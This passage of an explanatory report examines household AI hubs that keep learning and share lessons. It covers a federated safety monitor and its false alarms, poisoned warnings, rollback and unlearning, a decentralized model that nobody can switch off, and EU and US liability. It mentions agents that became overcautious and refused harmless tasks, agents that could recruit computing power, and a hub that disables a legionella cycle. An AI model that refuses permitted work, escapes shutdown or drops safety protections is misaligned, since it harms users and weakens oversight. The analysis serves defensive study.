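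Being selective is difficult because an attacker can disguise a bad lesson as a warning. A false alarm about the heat pump could lead every hub to turn off the heating in January. Genuine warnings can also make agents too cautious. Agents that remembered refusing harmful tasks completed fewer harmless ones, as described earlier, and sharing those memories could spread this problem to every hub on a street. A hub could act at once on a warning when its response is easy to reverse, such as pausing a new skill, and check with its owner before acting on the rest.

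### A monitor trained across owners

A monitor needs examples of unsafe behaviour to learn to detect it, but one household may never have experienced an attack, and its records are private. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used federated learning to train a monitor, FGLGuard, across several operators that each run their own team of agents.

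FGLGuard represents a team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as the links between them. A small neural network gives each agent a risk score s_j. Before an agent acts, the monitor compares a threshold with the larger of that agent's own score and the highest score among the agents that send it messages:

ŝ_j = max(s_j, highest s_i among the senders i)

The monitor can catch an agent that is acting on bad advice even when the agent's own text looks harmless. If the score is too high, the agent gets one chance to rewrite its answer before the monitor refuses it. The network has about half a million weights and takes about 50 milliseconds per check on an ordinary processor, so a home hub might be able to run it.

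Yu and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

| Training of the monitor | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing monitor, trained on other data | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
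| One operator's records alone | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Similar operators' records, pooled centrally | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Similar operators' records, federated | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Federated training did at least as well as pooling, though the systems also differed in design. But the monitor works only on the kinds of activity it was trained on. Monitors trained on one domain and tested on another averaged 0.54 to 0.57. When operators from four domains trained one monitor together, it scored 0.67, 0.80 and 0.59 on the three tests in the table. An operator therefore has to contribute its own records to get useful protection, which is a problem for operators with no examples of attacks. In an extreme test where half the operators had no such examples, the score fell to 0.58.

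In live tests on AgentDojo, FGLGuard reduced the attack success rate from 40.1% to 23.0%. With a stricter threshold, it blocked 0 to 5% of the work on six sets of legitimate problems and lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points. A large language model acting as judge blocked 17 to 54% of the same work.

Blocking even 5% of safe tasks could be too much for a household. In the test sets, 38 to 53% of cases were unsafe, far more than would be normal on a hub. If one task in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that catches every unsafe task and blocks 5% of the safe ones will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. FGLGuard would also miss many unsafe tasks, so owners might learn to ignore it.

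The federation was simulated, and its server would still receive updates that can leak private data. Each operator also saw all the messages within its own team. On a street, an unsafe plan might form between hubs in different households, and no household would see the whole graph. Federated training lets owners share what they have learned about attacks, but they would also have to share some of their messages to detect an attack that crosses several homes.

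## Monitoring, correcting and answering for agents that diverge

A monitor can show that an agent is behaving unsafely, but someone must then correct the agent and answer for any harm it has done. The manufacturer of a frozen model can do both, because it knows exactly what it shipped and can repair every copy with one update. When each device keeps learning, the manufacturer no longer knows what is on the devices, and one repair may not work on all of them.

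### What testers lose sight of

Twelve hubs that each update an adapter every night produce 4,380 versions in a year. The manufacturer has tested only the version it shipped. Soltoggio and colleagues point out that testing a continual learner has to continue while the agent is in use. The tests also have to measure more than performance on the current task, including how much the agent has forgotten and how well it applies old knowledge to new tasks.

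The manufacturer could test a random sample of hubs. If it tests 300 out of a million and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would fail. Almost 10,000 hubs could still be unsafe, and the manufacturer wouldn't know which ones. To lower the limit to one hub in 100,000, it would have to test 300,000, and repeat the testing after each night's learning.

Each hub holds the records that could explain its behaviour, and nobody has the records of the whole street. Kanjo and Aslanov accept that nobody could enforce accountability from a single point in such a population. They warn that updates can make sense for each device but together reinforce a bias or make the whole system worse. They propose limiting harm instead of enforcing perfect compliance, and expect each device's records to preserve accountability. Those records can show what one hub did, but if several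 hubs caused the harm together, an investigator needs records from several households, and those households may have good reasons to refuse.

### Controls over one learning cycle

Several controls could make up for part of this loss. The table lists them in the order they apply, starting before a hub learns anything.

| Control | Who operates it | Cost to privacy | Cost to autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
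| Limits on learning | The manufacturer or a regulator, and the owner can tighten them | None | Unusual households can't teach the hub what they need |
| Signed updates | Whoever issues the keys | Shows which hubs learned from which | Excludes hubs without a recognised key |
| Tests before acceptance | The hub, with the manufacturer's tests | Little, unless a server grades the answers | The manufacturer decides what counts as safe |
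| Staged release | The manufacturer | Trial households report their results | Some households take the risk first, and the rest wait |
| Private fleet statistics | The manufacturer, on protected servers | Small and measurable | Little, if households can decline |
| Return to a saved state | The owner or the manufacturer | Old records stay on the device | The household loses what the hub has learned since |
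| Shutdown | The owner for one hub, the manufacturer for all of its own | None | The household loses the service |

Limits work best when ordinary software outside the model enforces them. For example, a hub might learn any bedroom temperature, while a fixed program ignores settings below 15 or above 23 degrees. Testers need to check that program only once, because it behaves the same way on every hub, whatever the model has learned. But limits cover only the dangers that designers thought of. Hubs can also cause harm together while each one stays within its limits, as the electric cars did when they all charged at three in the morning.

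To sign an update, the sender calculates a short code from the update and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who sent the update and that nobody has changed it since. A signature doesn't make the contents safe, because a genuine sender can still send a faulty file, as CrowdStrike did. Signatures are more useful for tracing a problem afterwards. If each hub adds its signature when it passes on a written lesson, the signatures show which hubs the lesson came through. Such a history soon becomes useless when hubs average their weights. On a ring of twelve hubs, for example, every hub's weights contain a contribution from every other hub after six rounds.

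Soltoggio and colleagues recommend that agents test knowledge from others before using it. Testing uses energy and storage, as described earlier, and it is also difficult because a hub must test each lesson in combination with what it already knows. One lesson might be to open the door to couriers when nobody answers, and another to treat anyone carrying a parcel as a courier. Together, they would let in any burglar carrying a parcel. A hub with 20 lessons has 190 pairs to check.

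Developers who use staged releases, like those CrowdStrike adopted, can choose the trial group at random. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes how companies already test new models by routing randomly selected users to them and comparing the results with the current version's. If an update harms one household in 1,000, a random trial in 1,000 households has a 37% chance of missing the problem, and a trial in 3,000 has a 5% chance. A short trial can also miss harm that develops slowly.

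No manufacturer stages the release of lessons that hubs learn from their neighbours. The hubs could instead use each new lesson for a week before passing it on. This would give problems time to appear, but it would also delay useful warnings.

Private fleet statistics let a manufacturer see how its devices are doing overall without exposing any single one. Google collects such statistics from Recorder, a voice-recording app on its Pixel phones. According to Lagzdin and Ramage, phones send some transcripts to the sealed server hardware described earlier if their owners have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". There, a language model with four billion parameters sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The system can also use a language model to grade the summaries that the phone's own model writes. Testers of diverging agents need a similar method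 because it measures the model in use, on real data, rather than the version the company shipped.

If the manufacturer used ε = 1, as Google does for Recorder, a count of hubs would typically be off by about 1.4, like the earlier count of empty houses. A manufacturer with a million hubs would easily notice if 10,000 of them stopped refusing dangerous requests. If only three did, it could barely tell, and it could not find out which three. It could send the totals back to the hubs, so that each could compare itself with the rest and warn its owner if it was unusual. But the Welsh-speaking house might get these warnings all the time even though nothing was wrong.

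Restoring a saved state can repair a hub that learns alone, but in a network, averaging with its neighbours may undo the repair. Suppose a bad update has moved all four hubs in the earlier ring to 30 degrees, and number 8 returns to its saved value of 18. In the next round of averaging it moves to (18 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 26, and all four hubs eventually settle at 27. To get back to 18, they must all return to their saved values before they average again. A manufacturer can order this for its own hubs but not for a competitor's.

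Nobody can shut down all the hubs on a street when they come from several manufacturers, and doing so in January could leave homes without heating. It may be enough to stop a hub from learning and sharing but keep it running, or to hand the heating over to an ordinary thermostat. Manufacturers could also make a hub's permission to learn expire every month unless they renewed it, so a hub that lost contact with its manufacturer would stop learning when its permission expired. This would make the hubs much easier to stop as a group, but it would give whoever renews the permissions power over every household's hub.

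### Deleting a lesson that others have learned

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This is easy for a simple average. Suppose a hub sets the bedroom temperature to the average of ten nights, nine at 17 degrees and one at 27, when somebody was ill. The average is 18. To forget the unusual night, the hub calculates

(10 × 18 − 27) / 9 = 17

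This works because each night contributes separately to the total. In a neural network, however, each training step starts from the weights produced by earlier steps, so one night's record affects the gradients on all later nights. If the hub subtracts only that night's step, these later effects remain.

Retraining without an unwanted record takes less compute if developers divide the records into groups and train a separate adapter on each. The hub then retrains only the adapter whose group contained the record. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to do worse on the unwanted record. These methods are faster, but they can damage other knowledge or leave traces of the record.

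Unlearning becomes harder once other devices have absorbed the knowledge. In the ring of four hubs, number 8 started at 21 degrees, the others started at 17, and averaging brought them all to 18. Number 8's value now makes up a quarter of each hub's average, so each hub could remove it:

(18 − 21/4) / (3/4) = 17

But the other hubs would need to know number 8's exact value, which privacy protection is supposed to hide. If the hubs also trained on their own data between rounds, subtraction would fail for the same reason as in a single network.

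Removing the lesson also requires every device that received it to delete its copy. In the earlier model of contagion, a bad lesson with R = 1.5 reached 171 hubs after ten rounds. If each hub has a 95% chance of carrying out a deletion request, about nine will still have the lesson, and the chance that none will is about one in 6,000. A single remaining copy could restart the spread. Soltoggio and colleagues compare the problem to removing information from the internet after it has spread.

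One proposal is to label knowledge and keep it in separate modules, which would make it easier to understand. Separate modules could also make deletion easier. For example, a hub that stores each neighbour's lessons in a separate adapter can discard one adapter without changing anything else except any notes derived from it.

As with other repairs, it is hard to prove that a hub has forgotten something, because a better test might still find a trace of it. Manufacturers may therefore prefer to tell every hub not to act on the bad lesson. That is quicker than deletion, but the knowledge remains, and each hub must keep following the instruction as it learns.

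### The No-Off Problem

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Alexander Long, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which no single party can halt a model that many people have trained together. In Protocol Learning, participants lend their computers to train one very large model and receive part-ownership in return. Each computer holds only some of the weights. The design must prevent anyone from assembling a full copy, because that person could run the model more cheaply elsewhere and make the shares worthless. On the street, by contrast, every hub holds a complete model that its owner can switch off.

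A few people can stop a centrally run model by cutting the power to its servers, but a Protocol Learning model keeps running as long as the remaining participants together hold all the weights. Suppose the model is split into 100 parts with 50 holders each, and 90% of the holders leave at random. The chance that a given part loses all its holders is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the chance that every part survives is about 60%. People who leave also give up income, and a profitable model attracts replacements. Long adds that a model capable of influencing people could recruit more computing power, even without self-awareness.

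Long suggests one way to stop a training run in an emergency. If the network only spot-checks participants' work, outsiders could spend a lot of money to join the run repeatedly and ruin it with bad gradients. Better checking would protect honest training from Byzantine devices, but it would also block this intervention, and physically disrupting the communication network might then be the only option left. Bad gradients also wouldn't necessarily stop a model that had finished training.

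Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of Protocol Learning, but argues that the approach lowers the overall risk from advanced AI. Shared ownership would give small countries and companies a say in how models develop. It would also weaken the race between companies, because participants working together could assemble more computing power than any competitor. The training method and data would be public, so people could look for dangerous flaws. Nobody could take a copy of the weights, so removing the model's safeguards would require the agreement of other participants.

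Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops such systems, and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The paper also presents arguments about the risks but does not measure them.

Public training data would help researchers, but Long overstates its value by writing that openness removes all risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Shao and colleagues' agents became less safe after training on coding problems that contained nothing openly harmful, so people could have read all the data without seeing the danger. Keeping the weights private also prevents outside researchers from examining the model itself. When agents learn from private household records, the data can't be published at all.

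Shared governance has a similar drawback. If removing a safeguard requires many people to agree, stopping the model may too, and those people may earn money from keeping it running. Long concedes that participants with more computing power would have more influence and that large data centres could join. A few companies might therefore end up in control after all. Rival networks could also race each other.

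The approach might also make the models themselves more dangerous. Long cites estimates that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 leading AI chips would draw. If Protocol Learning attracted computing power on that scale, it could produce models that are more capable than any company's and harder to stop. Long makes a reasonable case that shared ownership would reduce the concentration of power, but not that this benefit outweighs the loss of an off switch.

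### Rules for products that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model can thus change the data it later receives. For example, if a hub stops heating the spare room, the family stops using the room, and the hub's records then confirm that it doesn't need heating.

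Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to faults that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Developers must take measures against poisoning where appropriate, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system more robust.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must assess whether it complies with the Act. If a later change affects compliance, the system normally counts as new and needs another assessment. *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from continued learning, provided that the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Without this exemption, each device that learned something significant could need its own assessment. CERRE adds that learned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

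It isn't always clear which changes a plan covers. In one of CERRE's examples, a company regularly retrains a recruitment system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. CERRE calls for official guidance with examples of what does and doesn't count as a substantial modification. Companies that update AI products would benefit from clearer rules, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series.

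These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model of device that first goes on sale before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether learning on the device could count as such a change.

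Many home assistants may never fall under the EU's high-risk rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, AI that only provides assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component, so a hub that only orders milk is probably exempt. AI whose failure would endanger health or safety is a safety component, but it is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU laws.

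Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale, which a recital of the Act describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that keep learning. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, that company becomes its new provider. The original provider must then share documentation and known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules are better suited to a chain of companies that know each other than to a street of hubs that modify one another every night.

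In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers automatic changes and changes that differ between devices, as long as the plan specifies them.

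Suppose a patient wears a heart monitor that adapts its alarm to the wearer. A plan for this monitor could set a range for the alarm threshold and require the monitor to keep detecting a certain share of dangerous rhythms in a test. A plan for monitors that learn from each other would be harder to write, because the manufacturer would have to explain in advance how it would check lessons learned from patients it knows nothing about.

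The AI Act and the FDA's plans are mainly meant to prevent harm, while the European Union's Product Liability Directive determines who pays for it. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If the defect came from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it left the factory.

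### One illness and two hubs

Liability is harder to assign when products cause harm together. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system uses this score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The first system's vendor then recalibrates it within an approved plan, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems are still set up for the old scores, so they may perform worse even though they haven't changed. The combination can therefore become more dangerous even if no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

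On the street, no hospital chooses the systems or knows which ones are connected. Suppose numbers 8 and 11 are in the EU and have hubs from different manufacturers. Both houses have heat pumps that heat the hot-water tank to 60 degrees once a week to kill legionella, bacteria that can cause severe pneumonia. The family at number 8 bathes the baby and washes clothes every day, so water never stays in the tank for long. Their hub learns that skipping the weekly cycle saves energy, and shares this lesson. The hub at number 11 tries it and adopts it because the electricity bill falls. The retired teacher who lives there uses little hot water, so the bacteria multiply in the lukewarm tank and the teacher falls seriously ill.

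The illness would not have happened if number 8's hub had not shared the lesson or if number 11's hub had rejected it. Several parties could be partly responsible.

| Party | Reason to hold it responsible | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of number 8's hub | The hub sent out a lesson that was dangerous in other homes | Whether it had to consider homes that it doesn't serve |
| Manufacturer of number 11's hub | The hub accepted the lesson and turned off the cycle | Whether a reasonable test would have revealed the danger |
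| Manufacturer of the heat pumps | It let other software turn off a health protection | Whether the hubs ignored its instructions |
| Family at number 8 | They allowed their hub to share lessons | Whether they could have known what it sent |
| Retired teacher | The teacher allowed the hub to learn from others | Whether anybody had explained the risk |

If number 11's hub went on the market after 9 December 2026, the teacher's best claim under the directive is probably against the hub's manufacturer. The company might reply that the dangerous lesson came from a competitor's product. But the directive treats changes by third parties as within a manufacturer's control if it authorises or consents to them, and the company designed its hub to accept lessons from others. A court would still have to decide whether that design amounts to consent to this lesson. The family at number 8 would probably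 fall outside the directive, which targets manufacturers and other businesses, so any claim against them would depend on national law.

The AI Act might not help. A hub that controls the weekly cycle could count as a safety component because the cycle protects health, but only some products with safety components are high-risk. Even if this product is, the duties for such products don't start until August 2028.

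Who is at fault could depend on one missing condition. If number 8's hub wrote that the weekly cycle is unnecessary "in homes that use a lot of hot water", and number 11's hub dropped those words when it condensed the lesson into a note, the fault lies mainly with number 11's hub. If number 8's hub never included them, its manufacturer is more to blame. The original lesson may exist only in number 8's records, which also show when the family bathes the baby. The directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence at its disposal, but records that never left a family's hub may not be at the manufacturer's disposal.

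The directive helps the teacher in two ways. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. If both hub manufacturers are liable, the teacher can claim the full amount from either one. The manufacturers would then have to divide the cost between them, which would still require finding out which hub lost the condition.
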